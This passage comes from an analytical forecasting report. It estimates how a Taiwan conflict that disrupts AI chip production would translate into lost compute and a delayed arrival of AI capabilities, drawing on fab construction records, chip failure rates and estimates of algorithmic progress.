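Whether a level drop or lost years of growth better describes the years after the war depends on why growth slows. If growth slows because the industry has become large, a war that keeps it smaller also postpones the slowdown, and the whole path shifts later. For example, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. A company that lost two years of chips would still be building smaller clusters with shorter lead times, so it would face these delays later, when it reached the same size. Spending limits work similarly, since a smaller industry is further from reaching them.

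A level drop fits a disruption that removes the same share of compute every year. If a government permanently took 30% of its country's AI chips for military work, developers would have 70% of baseline compute at every date. They would lag the baseline by about five months if compute grows 2.2x a year, and by 1.6 years if it grows 1.25x.

Destroying installed chips would not by itself cause a lasting level drop. If a war destroyed 10% of the stock but did not affect production, the stock would be 90% of the baseline on the first day and 95% after a year, as new chips arrived. For the stock to stay 10% below its baseline, production would also have to stay 10% below its own.

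For the same reason, the 5.4-year lag is an extreme case. Suppose EUV machines limit chip output in 2031 and a war destroys 70% of them. Europe 2031 assumes there will be about 700 machines that year. If that number had been growing 1.25x a year, ASML would be adding about 175 machines a year. The level-drop formula applies the same 1.25x growth to the remaining 210 machines, which adds only 53. But ASML's factory is in the Netherlands and could still deliver 175. After one year there would be 385 machines, or 44% of the expected 875, where a lasting level drop would leave 30%. These numbers are illustrative, and new machines also need fabs to go in. After a war in a slow-growing industry, a level drop will usually overstate the lag in later years unless the machine suppliers have lost capacity too.

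### Chips that fail or retire

The calculations so far assume that every installed chip keeps working. During a halt, though, replacing failed chips uses up a large part of the little production that remains.

A Meta study of its Llama model found that 9% of AI chips failed in a year, according to SpaceDaily. If 9% of the chips installed at the start of each year fail, in both the worked example and the baseline, then in the first year of the conflict failures remove 0.09 of the starting stock and new chips add 0.12. Three quarters of the new chips therefore replace broken ones. After two years the stock is 1.06 times its starting size, against 4.56 in the baseline, and the lag is 1.9 years instead of the 1.7 years without failures. If the same conflict lasted four years, failures would raise the lag from 3.5 to 3.9 years.

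Some critics of AI companies' accounting, including the investor Michael Burry, think AI chips realistically last only two or three years. Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six. If every chip stopped working at three years old, the only original chips still running after two years of conflict would be the 55% that were less than a year old at the start. New chips would add 0.24 times the starting stock, bringing the total to 0.79, against 4.39 for a baseline with the same three-year limit. The lag would be 2.2 years, longer than the conflict, because developers would have less compute than on the day it began.

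That last result is probably too pessimistic, because the argument for short chip lives is mostly economic. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that once Blackwell, the generation after the H100, is widely available, H100s will stop being worth running in data centers short of power. A newer chip does more work with the same electricity. In a shortage, few newer chips would compete for that power, so owners would keep old chips running until they broke. The 9% failure rate is therefore a better input for a disruption than the two- or three-year life, though chips might fail faster if spare parts also came from Taiwan.

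Chip retirement makes little difference to the long-run lag, which still settles near two years if production restarts at the old pace and the same failure rate applies to both paths.

### Reading a published chart or model

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, a level drop appears as a sudden fall to a path that stays a constant vertical distance below the baseline. Lost years appear as a flat stretch followed by the original curve, shifted to the right by a constant horizontal distance. If growth is steady, the baseline is a straight line and both gaps stay constant, so the gaps don't distinguish the two. The forecaster then has to look at dates when growth is slowing or read the method.

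The line on a chart may also become less steep, which is how Whitfill and colleagues model OpenAI's spending slowdown. The gap from the old trend widens every year, so later milestones slip further. Their delay for month-long tasks is four years if the AI has to succeed half the time and seven years if it has to succeed 80% of the time, a level it reaches later. After a temporary disruption, the line would instead return to its old slope or become steeper.

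Small gaps can also come from how the lines are drawn. In the same chart, the two compute paths are at different heights between 2025 and 2027, before any slowdown, because one starts from the fitted trend and the other from the last data point, as Whitfill and colleagues explain. Their forecast uses only the slopes, so the gap doesn't affect it, but a reader could easily mistake it for a level drop.

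Code shows more clearly than a chart whether a model assumes that production recovers, because the reader can look for the line that restores it. The simulation in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* has no such line. The leading American company's supply of new chips drops in the month of the invasion, then resumes its old growth from the lower level the next month.

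These choices have the same long-run effect as a permanent level drop. Excluding the chips the company takes over from its rivals, its compute lag settles at 2.0 years if supply falls 12-fold and 2.4 years if it falls 18-fold. The lag is this short, despite the loss of more than 90% of supply, because growth resumes at once. If supply stayed at its reduced level for two years before growing again, the lag would settle two years longer, at 4.0 to 4.4 years.

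Estimates given in words need the same check. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The 20 months is the time rivals would take to match TSMC's technology. A 20-month compute lag would leave 27% of baseline compute at 2.2x annual growth, but the lag could be longer because rivals would need more time to match TSMC's volume. The second estimate is a drop in production to a fixed level, so AI developers would get almost no new chips for 15 years, and the lag would grow by about a year every year until production recovered.

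## Estimating how long rebuilding would take

The compute lag after a war depends mostly on how far production is below its baseline when the fabs reopen, so a forecaster needs to know how long it would take to bring output back. Published estimates range from 20 months to 15 years. They differ so widely partly because they measure different processes, which run like three separate clocks:

- moving a chip design to a manufacturer that is still working
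- building new fabs
- regaining TSMC's yields and skills (yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work)

Some steps in rebuilding can happen at the same time, so adding up their durations overestimates the total. Suppose a design takes three years to move, a new fab takes four years to build, and its yields take another year to reach a normal level. A company that starts moving the design and building the fab together would have full output after five years, rather than eight.

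### Moving a design to another manufacturer

In the exchange about TSMC's importance, Sanders listed what would have to happen before Nvidia could replace the company. Nvidia would bid for capacity at Samsung, and Samsung would work out which existing contracts it could get out of. Engineers from both companies would adapt the chip to Samsung's design rules, make the masks, start production and fix the early manufacturing problems. Sanders ended the list with building enough fabs for all of TSMC's former customers, a separate and slower job.

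Sanders didn't put a time on each step. The times below are rough estimates.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Win capacity and free it from other contracts | 1 month | 6 months |
| Adapt the design to the new process | 9 months | 18 months |
| Make masks and test wafers | 4 months (one round) | 12 months (two rounds) |
| Raise output and fix yield problems | 6 months | 12 months |
| **Total** | **20 months** | **4 years** |

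Designing a new cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, and adapting an existing design should take somewhat less time if it goes well. Microwave Journal reports that making a chip takes four to six months and more than 500 stages, so test wafers should take that long too. If engineers find a fault in the first wafers, they have to correct the design and wait another four to six months.

TSMC's plans are a useful guide to the last step. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026), a summary of the company's October earnings call, reports that TSMC expects to start trial production of its next major process in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Elon Musk's proposed Terafab chip project has a similar gap, with targets of a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though Musk acknowledged considerable uncertainty (Observer, *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as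 TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges*, 2026). Both plans involve a new process, so raising output on a process Samsung already runs should be quicker.

Wei's estimate of five years is longer than the high total, but it includes preparing capacity, which may mean building it. Some companies may have a head start. IBTimes UK's *Samsung Foundry Wins Trust Over Intel as Clients Eye Taylor Facility Shift* reports that Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm are looking for second suppliers, and that Samsung is ahead of Intel as an American alternative to TSMC. The article doesn't show that any of these customers has finished test chips. A company that has finished them could start raising output right away, which would take 6 to 12 months.

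Moving designs to other advanced fabs can't by itself restore the old level of production, because those fabs are too small. They also can't easily drop their current products. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a study by the research organization RAND, notes that a fab set up for one leading-edge product cannot readily switch to another.

### Building new fabs

TSMC's Arizona site offers the best evidence of how long it takes to build an advanced fab outside Taiwan. TSMC announced its first fab there in May 2020, the second in December 2022 and the third in April 2024, according to Xataka On.

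The first fab opened about a year late. Construction began in April 2021, and that July TSMC confirmed that mass production would start in the first quarter of 2024, as *Apple's Chip Partner TSMC to Begin Mass Production of 5nm Chips* (MacRumors, 2021) reported. Two years later, the company moved the date to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers. *TSMC complains it can’t find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Liu might fly in engineers from Taiwan to help finish the plant. By October 2024, Wei expected volume production at the beginning of 2025.

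TSMC also delayed the opening of its second fab, first planned for 2026, to 2027 or 2028, according to The Japan Times (2024). Construction is now complete, and according to Observer, high-volume production will start in the third quarter of 2027.

| Fab | Announced | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | May 2020 | Start of 2025 | 4 years 8 months |
| Arizona, second | December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | About 4 years 8 months |
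| Arizona, third | April 2024 | Mid-2028 (estimated) | About 4 years 2 months |
| Tainan, Taiwan, extra 3-nanometer fab | October 2026 | First half of 2028 (planned) | 15 to 20 months |

The date for the third Arizona fab assumes that going from receiving equipment to volume production takes about nine months, the same as for the second fab. The first fab needed about two years for that stage, so TSMC seems to have learned something. But the second fab has taken as long as the first from announcement to production.

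Part of that time was probably commercial delay. In January 2024, Liu said that TSMC's decisions about overseas fabs depended on customers' needs and the level of government subsidy. A company that urgently needed a fab wouldn't wait for either, so the Arizona record overstates how long an emergency project would take. Three to five years from the start of construction is a reasonable range. The low end is close to TSMC's original plan for its first Arizona fab.

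The Tainan fab shows how much faster TSMC can build in Taiwan than in Arizona. The comparison isn't exact, because TSMC may have prepared the Tainan site before the announcement, but the difference is large, and Taiwan's suppliers and experienced workers would explain much of it. A war would stop companies from building advanced fabs in the place where they build them fastest.

Replacing Taiwan's production also requires building many fabs. The Semiconductor Industry Association projects that by 2032 the United States will make 28% of chips below 10 nanometers and Taiwan 47%, according to Tom's Hardware. The RAND study, using older data, puts Taiwan's share of capacity for those chips at over 90%. So about a decade of subsidized building is expected to move roughly half of this production out of Taiwan. This peacetime pace is a useful check on any claim that the world could replace all of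 Taiwan's fabs in two or three years.

New fabs would also need EUV machines. Yadav and Reason report that TSMC owns half of all ASML machines. If that holds for EUV, and nearly all of TSMC's are in Taiwan, destroying its fabs in 2031 would remove about 350 of the 700 machines that Europe 2031 forecasts. ASML could replace those in two years if it made 175 a year and sent them all to the new fabs. It could do this while the fabs were being built, and could also redirect machines meant for Taiwan. EUV supply would therefore limit how many fabs could open early, but wouldn't necessarily add years to the total rebuilding time.

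Other equipment could be harder to get. According to Observer, TSMC has begun talking to its suppliers about machines that use fewer rare-earth parts, in case China restricts exports. China would have a strong reason to do so in a war, and the restrictions could slow deliveries to new fabs in every country at once.

### The 2020–2023 shortage

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 was a milder disruption. Goldman Sachs put the shortfall at around 20%, and supply took about three years to catch up with demand even though almost no fabs had been destroyed. Building a fab takes roughly as long, although weaker demand for phones and computers also helped end the shortage.

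The RAND study attributes the shortage to a single fire in March 2021 at a Renesas chip factory near Tokyo. This is probably wrong, because the shortage had already begun. The newspaper headline that the study cites says the fire "fuels" concerns about supply. More likely, the industry had so little spare capacity that losing one factory made an existing shortage much worse.

The comparison with AI chips has limits. Most of the missing chips were cheap, older types, so manufacturers had less reason to build new fabs for them. AI chips are far more profitable, so investment would come faster. But losing Taiwan would remove a several times larger share of the supply, along with many of the engineers who would build replacement fabs.

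### Regaining yields and skills

The evidence on skills from TSMC's Arizona plant is more hopeful. Fortune (2024) reported that early yields there were higher than in Taiwan, even before volume production began. TSMC's methods can therefore work in another country within a few months of a plant making its first chips.

TSMC's staff made this possible. The first engineers hired for Arizona went to Taiwan for training in April 2021, nearly four years before the fab opened. After an invasion, there might be no working fab to train in. Yadav and Reason emphasize tacit knowledge, the skills experienced workers have but can't easily write down, and think EUV machines might not run properly for even a day without someone managing them. Regaining TSMC's yields could therefore take almost no time if its engineers reach a new fab, or several years if they don't.

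Samsung and Intel have their own engineers and processes, so they wouldn't start from nothing, but they buy materials from Taiwan. The source of the 15-year estimate claims that neither company could make chips without Taiwanese inputs, and that replacing these would take years.

Taiwanese suppliers have been slow to move to the United States. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, Kim recalls that when he worked on US chip subsidies, suppliers told him to come back when there was a third US fab, because until then it made more sense to export from Taiwan. Materials plants also didn't qualify for the 25% tax credit, so the government would have had to pay around 40% of their cost instead of adding 5–15% to the credit.

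The third Arizona fab won't receive its equipment until September 2027, so many suppliers may still be in Taiwan when a conflict starts. But the US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* notes that several are already building significant facilities in Arizona, which will help Intel as well as TSMC. The claim that Samsung and Intel would stop completely therefore looks too strong, at least for later years. A smaller effect is plausible. If missing materials halved the surviving 10% of production, the world would lose 95% of production instead of 90%.

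South Korea might also be caught up in the war. One analyst cited by Tom's Hardware thinks an invasion of Taiwan would disrupt supply chains so much that South Korean chipmakers would not be viable alternatives. Companies could then move designs only to Intel and to fabs that Samsung and TSMC run outside the region.

### What the published estimates measure

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites the shortest estimate, 20 months, without giving the method behind it. The estimate covers matching TSMC's technology but not its volume. It equals the low-end total time for moving a design, and it can't reasonably represent more than that.

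Sanders's "handful of years" covers more, since the list of steps includes building fabs, but it is a judgment rather than a calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are less precise still, expecting an invasion to cut TSMC's output for AGI drastically for "many years". Tom's Hardware reports a similar figure from a researcher at the government bureau that runs Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six major fabs. The researcher warned that a single missile could stop iPhone production for about three years. That estimate concerns one product after damage to one site, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as the time needed to replace Taiwan's chip production.

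The 15-year estimate assumes the broadest loss, that of Taiwan's whole chip industry, including its specialist materials. It puts the cost of replacement in the trillions of dollars and assumes output would be at early-2000s levels for the 15 years needed to rebuild fabs, tools and expertise.

That drop is too large to follow from losing Taiwan alone. According to the RAND study, Taiwan makes 41% of the world's logic chips below 22 nanometers, so fabs elsewhere make 59%. Nobody made chips that small in the early 2000s. Production could fall that far only if most fabs outside Taiwan also stopped. The estimate therefore depends on the claim about Taiwanese inputs, and on nobody finding substitutes for them for many years.

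The drop is more believable for AI chips, because Taiwan makes about 90% of them. But a drop lasting fifteen years is not believable, because a company that started building in the first year would have a fab by the fifth, even if construction went as slowly as it did in Arizona.

### What money and AI could speed up

Emergency spending would help most where rebuilding is waiting on a decision. AI chipmakers could quickly outbid other customers, and governments could pay for fabs without years of negotiation. Extra funding could also pay to hire evacuated engineers and to try several test designs at once, so that one failure wouldn't delay work by a full round.

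Extra money would help less once construction was under way, because the number of people who know how to install the machines doesn't grow in proportion to the budget. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, and its American customers are pressing for more chips. Yet NOWnews reports that the second Arizona fab is only slightly ahead of its latest schedule.

A war could also make companies hesitate to build new fabs. Sanders pointed out that investors wouldn't know whether the conflict was about to spread or end, and either outcome would change the case for building. A company could spend $20 billion on a replacement fab, only for Taiwan's fabs to reopen within months. Government guarantees would reduce this problem, but the government would first have to accept that Taiwan's fabs were gone for years.

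AI could shorten the redesign, since engineers do that work in software. If it halved that step, moving a design would take about 16 to 39 months instead of 20 to 48, or around a fifth less time. AI might also find the causes of poor yields sooner. But wafers would still take months to produce and builders would still have to put up the fabs, so most of the delay would remain even with very good engineering software. This would change if AI-controlled robots could do much of the construction, but by then AI would probably have reached the capability level being forecast.

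### Ranges for the four cases

The table gives the time from the start of a conflict until the world's AI chip production returns to its pre-conflict rate. The times are judgments based on the records above, and they don't include the time needed to catch up with the baseline.

| Case | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs quarantine | 1 month | 4 months | 15 months |
| Blockade | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years |
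| Invasion, fabs left standing | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Invasion, fabs destroyed | 4 years | 7 years | 12 years |

A quarantine destroys nothing, so production returns soon after cargo moves freely again, with a few months to refill the production lines.

After a blockade, the fabs need fuel, materials and staff, not new buildings. In one RAND scenario, China cuts Taiwan's fuel imports until chip output falls to zero, and the study notes that China could easily reverse this by letting the fuel through. The high value includes 18 months of blockade and 18 of recovery. The first Arizona fab needed about two years after its equipment began to arrive, and restarting idle machines should usually be quicker than installing new ones.

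For an invasion that leaves the fabs standing, the middle value is two years of lost production and two of recovery. Engineers would have to repair sabotaged machines, replace missing staff and restore yields. Some new fabs elsewhere would also be opening by the fourth year. The worked example fits this case. With a two-year recovery, its compute lag settles near four years instead of two. The high value covers an occupation in which the fabs never reopen for most buyers, so the world has to replace them as if China had bombed them.

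If the fabs are destroyed, the middle value for recovery time is seven years, one less than the placeholder used earlier. It includes six months of hesitation, four and a half years to build the first replacements, and two more to open enough fabs and raise their yields. The low value assumes three years of emergency construction and one year to reach full output, with TSMC's engineers available from the start. The high value assumes two years of hesitation, five of construction, and five to rebuild lost skills and supplies.

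These ranges suit a conflict in 2026 or 2027. For a later one, the forecaster should check which fabs outside Taiwan are already under construction, because part of their building time will have passed. TSMC has five or six overseas projects under way, according to Observer. If a war began in 2028, the third Arizona fab could be months from opening instead of four years, provided its equipment and Taiwanese engineers had already arrived.

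## From less compute to a later arrival

The arrival delay is how many years later the forecast capability comes because of the disruption. It is usually shorter than the compute lag, because developers keep the chips they already have and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of them. It could be longer than the lag if a war stopped research as well as the supply of chips.

### The delay in the worked example

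Suppose the capability being forecast needs 100 times the effective compute available on the day the disruption starts. In the baseline, the compute stock grows 2.2x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, so effective compute grows 6.6x a year and reaches this threshold after 2.4 years. The threshold and the 3x are illustrative, like the example's other inputs.

In the disrupted case, the world loses 90% of production for two years, and output then restarts at its old pace.

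| End of year | Baseline effective compute | Disrupted stock | Gain from algorithms | Disrupted effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 1.12 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 44 | 1.24 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 287 | 2.44 | 27 | 66 |
| 4 | 1,900 | 5.08 | 81 | 411 |

Effective compute now passes 100 after 3.2 years, a delay of 0.8 years, although the stock is 1.8 years behind its baseline at that point. If algorithmic progress also slows to 2x a year during the two lost years, arrival comes after 3.6 years, a delay of 1.2 years.

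The delay is a weighted average of two lags. If compute normally grows by a factor of g each year and algorithms by a factor of a:

delay = w × compute lag + (1 − w) × algorithm lag

w = ln(g) / (ln(g) + ln(a))

The algorithm lag is how many years algorithms are behind where they would have been, and both lags are measured at the arrival date. In the worked example, w is 0.42 because compute supplies 42% of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale). Slowing algorithmic progress from 3x to 2x a year for two years puts algorithms 0.74 years behind. With a compute lag of 1.8 years, the delay is 0.42 × 1.8 + 0.58 × 0.74, or about 1.2 years.

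### The chips already installed

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts growth over the following year at 2.6x, which gives about 31 million by mid-2026. Roughly 25 million would be running if chips take three months to install. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, give a lower 2026 figure of 20 million AI chips. That may be a count of physical chips, or Epoch AI's H100e total from the end of 2025.

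Most of this stock is in the United States. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China.

The chip stock is unlikely to wear out during a two-year halt. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. In the worked example, the delay remains 0.8 years when the 9% annual failure rate from Meta's Llama study is applied to both paths.

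AI companies use their chips to train new models, run experiments that lead to better algorithms, and serve customers (inference). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year about evenly between serving customers and research and development. In 2024, a larger share went to research.

Most research compute goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. If that share held in 2025, final runs used about 5% of the company's total compute, experiments 45% and serving customers 50%.

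The exact split is uncertain. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024. This figure and the earlier one could both be right if the press report counted experimental training runs as training.

### Moving chips to research

A company that couldn't buy chips could still get a one-time increase in research compute by serving fewer customers. Raising research's share of its chips from 50% to 80% would give it 1.6x as much. If the whole industry did this, the delay in the worked example would fall from 0.8 to about 0.5 years.

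Final training runs have more room to grow. A company that used 5% of its compute for them could make one ten times larger by pausing its experiments, an increase equal to almost three years of growth in the compute stock. So a disruption might hardly delay a capability that needed only one very large run with known methods. But if the capability needed new algorithms, pausing the experiments would stop the work that finds them.

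Leading developers could also take chips from other users. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million probably running at the end of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects large companies to sustain their near-term growth this way, and cites an estimate that a single company may hold 10–40% of the world's data center AI chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic are already increasing their share, so much of this reallocation would happen without a war, and a forecaster should count only the additional reallocation that a war would cause.

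The shift would be limited because the developers don't control most of the chips and customers would bid for the same ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output already appears to be growing much faster than supply. A company that turned customers away would lose the revenue it needed to buy chips after the war.

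Using newer chips for customers and older ones for research would ease the conflict between the two. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Li's data, says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips had half of the world's peak compute in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks). In principle, owners could move all other chips, which had the other half of peak compute, to research and still serve customers with 73% of the inference capacity.

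The actual loss would probably be larger, because the inference figures come from a model of chip performance, and the newest Blackwell system reached about half of its modeled speed in a test with one large language model. If that held for all Blackwell chips and the other chips matched their modeled speed, moving the other chips would reduce inference capacity by 43%.

### How fast algorithms improve

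Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5x to 10x a year. An estimate of 3x covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from text. The two highest, 3.5x and 10x, cover all of training, including the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

Individual estimates also have wide ranges. Whitfill and colleagues derived the 3.5x estimate from growth in AI time horizons, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9x to 37x. They caution that the estimate rests on only two families of models.

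The table repeats the worked example with each rate, assuming the war doesn't affect it.

| Algorithmic progress a year | What the estimate covers | Baseline arrival (years) | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Pretraining, small models | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 2.5x | Pretraining, largest models | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 3x | Pretraining | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 3.5x | Whole process | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10x | Whole process | 1.5 | 0.4 |

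Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay because chips account for less of the growth. If algorithms improve 10x a year, developers reach the threshold before chip production restarts.

### Whether that progress needs new chips

These delays assume that algorithms improve just as fast without new chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the best reason to doubt this. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period, and the changes they tested gave less than a 10x gain in total. Including innovations they didn't test, they could account for less than 100x at small scale.

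Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. To reach a modest level of performance, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design. At a more demanding level it needed 29 times less, and the extrapolated figure for 2017 compute levels is 77 times. The switch to Transformers, along with a better rule for balancing model size against training data, accounts for 88% of the reconstructed gains (on a logarithmic scale).

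If this is right, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from using the same ideas with ever more compute, and that part would stop growing when compute stopped growing. But the largest models in the experiments had only about 29 million parameters, so applying the results to modern models requires a long extrapolation. The study also covers only pretraining, while much recent progress has come from later stages of training.

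*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether newer algorithms gain more from scale, using models released since late 2022. If they do, scores on a knowledge and reasoning test should rise more steeply with compute in later periods. The estimated slopes for later periods were all steeper than in the first, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against scale dependence, because every estimate is in the direction Gundlach and colleagues would predict. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that algorithms help equally at every scale and leaves the alternative to future work.

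Experiments need compute too. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the current level of algorithms, A, and on experimental compute, E:

rate of improvement ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra compute speeds up the search. In the long run, algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of E. The version that includes staff predicts that halving compute growth would cut progress in time horizons by about 45%. By the same formula, stopping compute growth would cut it by about 90%.

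That long-run result overstates the damage from a short halt, because the experiments would continue on existing chips. Suppose research effort stays fixed at its level on the first day of the war, λ is 1, and β is 1.05, which matches the λ/β ratio of about 0.95 cited for OpenAI. Starting from 3x a year, algorithms would improve 2.1x in the first year and 1.5x in the second, or 3.1x over the two years instead of 9x. The illustrative slowdown to 2x a year is therefore slightly optimistic under this model.

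| Algorithmic progress during the two lost years | Assumption | Arrival (years) | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | No effect from the halt | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 2x a year | Illustrative slowdown | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 2.1x, then 1.5x | Research effort stays fixed | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 1.5x a year | Only the gains seen in small models continue | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| About 1.2x a year | Progress proportional to compute growth | 4.3 | 1.9 |
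| None | All research stops | 4.4 | 1.9 |

All rows except the fifth assume that progress returns to 3x a year once production restarts. In the fifth row, progress follows compute growth throughout, so the delay equals the compute lag. A middle estimate of 1.2 to 1.5 years seems reasonable, because a production halt would leave researchers and their current chips in place but remove the extra compute that has accompanied past progress.

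### Nearer and farther thresholds

If the baseline forecast reaches a threshold soon, a shortage has little time to delay it. The later the baseline date, the more the delay depends on how production recovers. The table assumes that algorithms keep improving 3x a year.

| Effective compute needed | Baseline arrival (years) | Delay if production returns to baseline after two years | Delay if it restarts at the old pace | Delay if it takes two more years to regain the old pace | Delay for destroyed fabs |
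|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10x | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 100x | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000x | 3.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 10,000x | 4.9 | Less than 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The last column uses the middle estimates for an invasion that destroys the fabs, with 90% of production lost for three years and four more years to regain the old output. The column before it fits an invasion that leaves the fabs standing. In that case, the delay at the 100x threshold rises from 1.1 to 1.6 years if algorithmic progress slows to 2x a year for the first two years.

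In the first three rows of the second delay column, the delay grows because the shortage is still getting worse or has only just ended. The delay then levels off because production grows at its normal rate again but never catches up. If production does catch up, a forecaster who expects AI in the 2040s can almost ignore a two-year halt in the late 2020s.

Whitfill and colleagues model a permanent slowdown and find that allowing for diminishing returns to compute raises the delay for AI that can do week-long tasks from two years to seven. Diminishing returns affect the delay from a temporary halt much less, because they raise the effective compute that a task needs and so move the forecast down the table, where the delay changes little from row to row.

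### When AI systems do much of the research

AI systems that wrote code, ran experiments and proposed new ideas could keep algorithms improving while chips were scarce. How much they helped would depend on how well extra research labor can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated this from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They checked whether the companies used more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

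The elasticity of substitution is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other and near 0 when research needs both in fixed proportions. One version of the model gave an estimate of 2.58. The other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the size of the largest models, gave about 0. Both estimates use only 27 observations and assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, so the data can't settle the question.

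Even in the pessimistic version, a chip halt would do less harm than it seems. The key factor in that version is how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. If a shortage stopped those models from growing, the company's existing chips could run as many of these experiments as before, unless it put more of its chips into one giant training run.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could speed up its own development with no growth in staff or compute, which is roughly what would have to happen during a long halt. They calculate that this would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, though it has been rising. On those figures, algorithmic progress would slow during a halt, but AI systems would reduce the slowdown.

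If AI had already raised algorithmic progress to 10x per year when the war began, the delay in the worked example would depend on whether that pace required new chips. The delay would be 0.4 years if the pace continued on existing chips, and 1.5 years if it depended on new chips and fell to 2x during the halt. A forecaster who expects AI to automate research soon should therefore use a wider range of delays, with more probability at both ends.

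AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. According to Li, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for peak compute, because newer chips are much better at this work. If AI research labor depends on that capacity, a halt causes a longer delay than we would estimate from H100e figures. Replacing 2.2x with 4.6x in the worked example raises the delay from 0.8 years to about one year. The 4.6x growth rate probably won't last, because the change to Blackwell was an unusually large improvement and Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

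### Could the delay exceed the lag?

Some people expect a war to delay AI by more than the loss of chips alone would, because investors might withdraw, governments might take over data centers, and researchers might leave or be drafted. Under the weighted-average formula, the delay exceeds the compute lag only if algorithms fall further behind than compute does, or if AI developers lose access to working chips.

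Lost investment would add to the delay gradually. Cunningham and colleagues describe how better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute. A shortage that held back AI products would therefore also reduce the money for new chips. If production grew only 1.5x a year after the restart in the worked example, the delay would still be 0.8 years at the 100x threshold, but at 10,000x it would be 1.3 years instead of 0.8. The compute lag would grow too, so slower growth alone wouldn't make the delay longer than the lag.

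If governments took half of all AI chips for military work and kept them, the delay would grow by about four and a half months. They would have to take almost 90% to raise the delay from 0.8 years to the length of the compute lag. Military AI work might also contribute to general progress, in which case not all of that compute would be lost.

Losing researchers could matter more. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that a 1% fall in staff at OpenAI reduces research effort by about 0.67%. If a war halved the research staff at the leading companies, research effort would fall by 37%, which would initially slow algorithmic progress from 3x to about 2x a year. That gives the 1.2-year delay in the worked example, before counting any effect of the chip shortage on experiments. A draft, visa restrictions or people fleeing threatened cities could each reduce staff, but losing half seems unlikely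 unless the war reached the United States.

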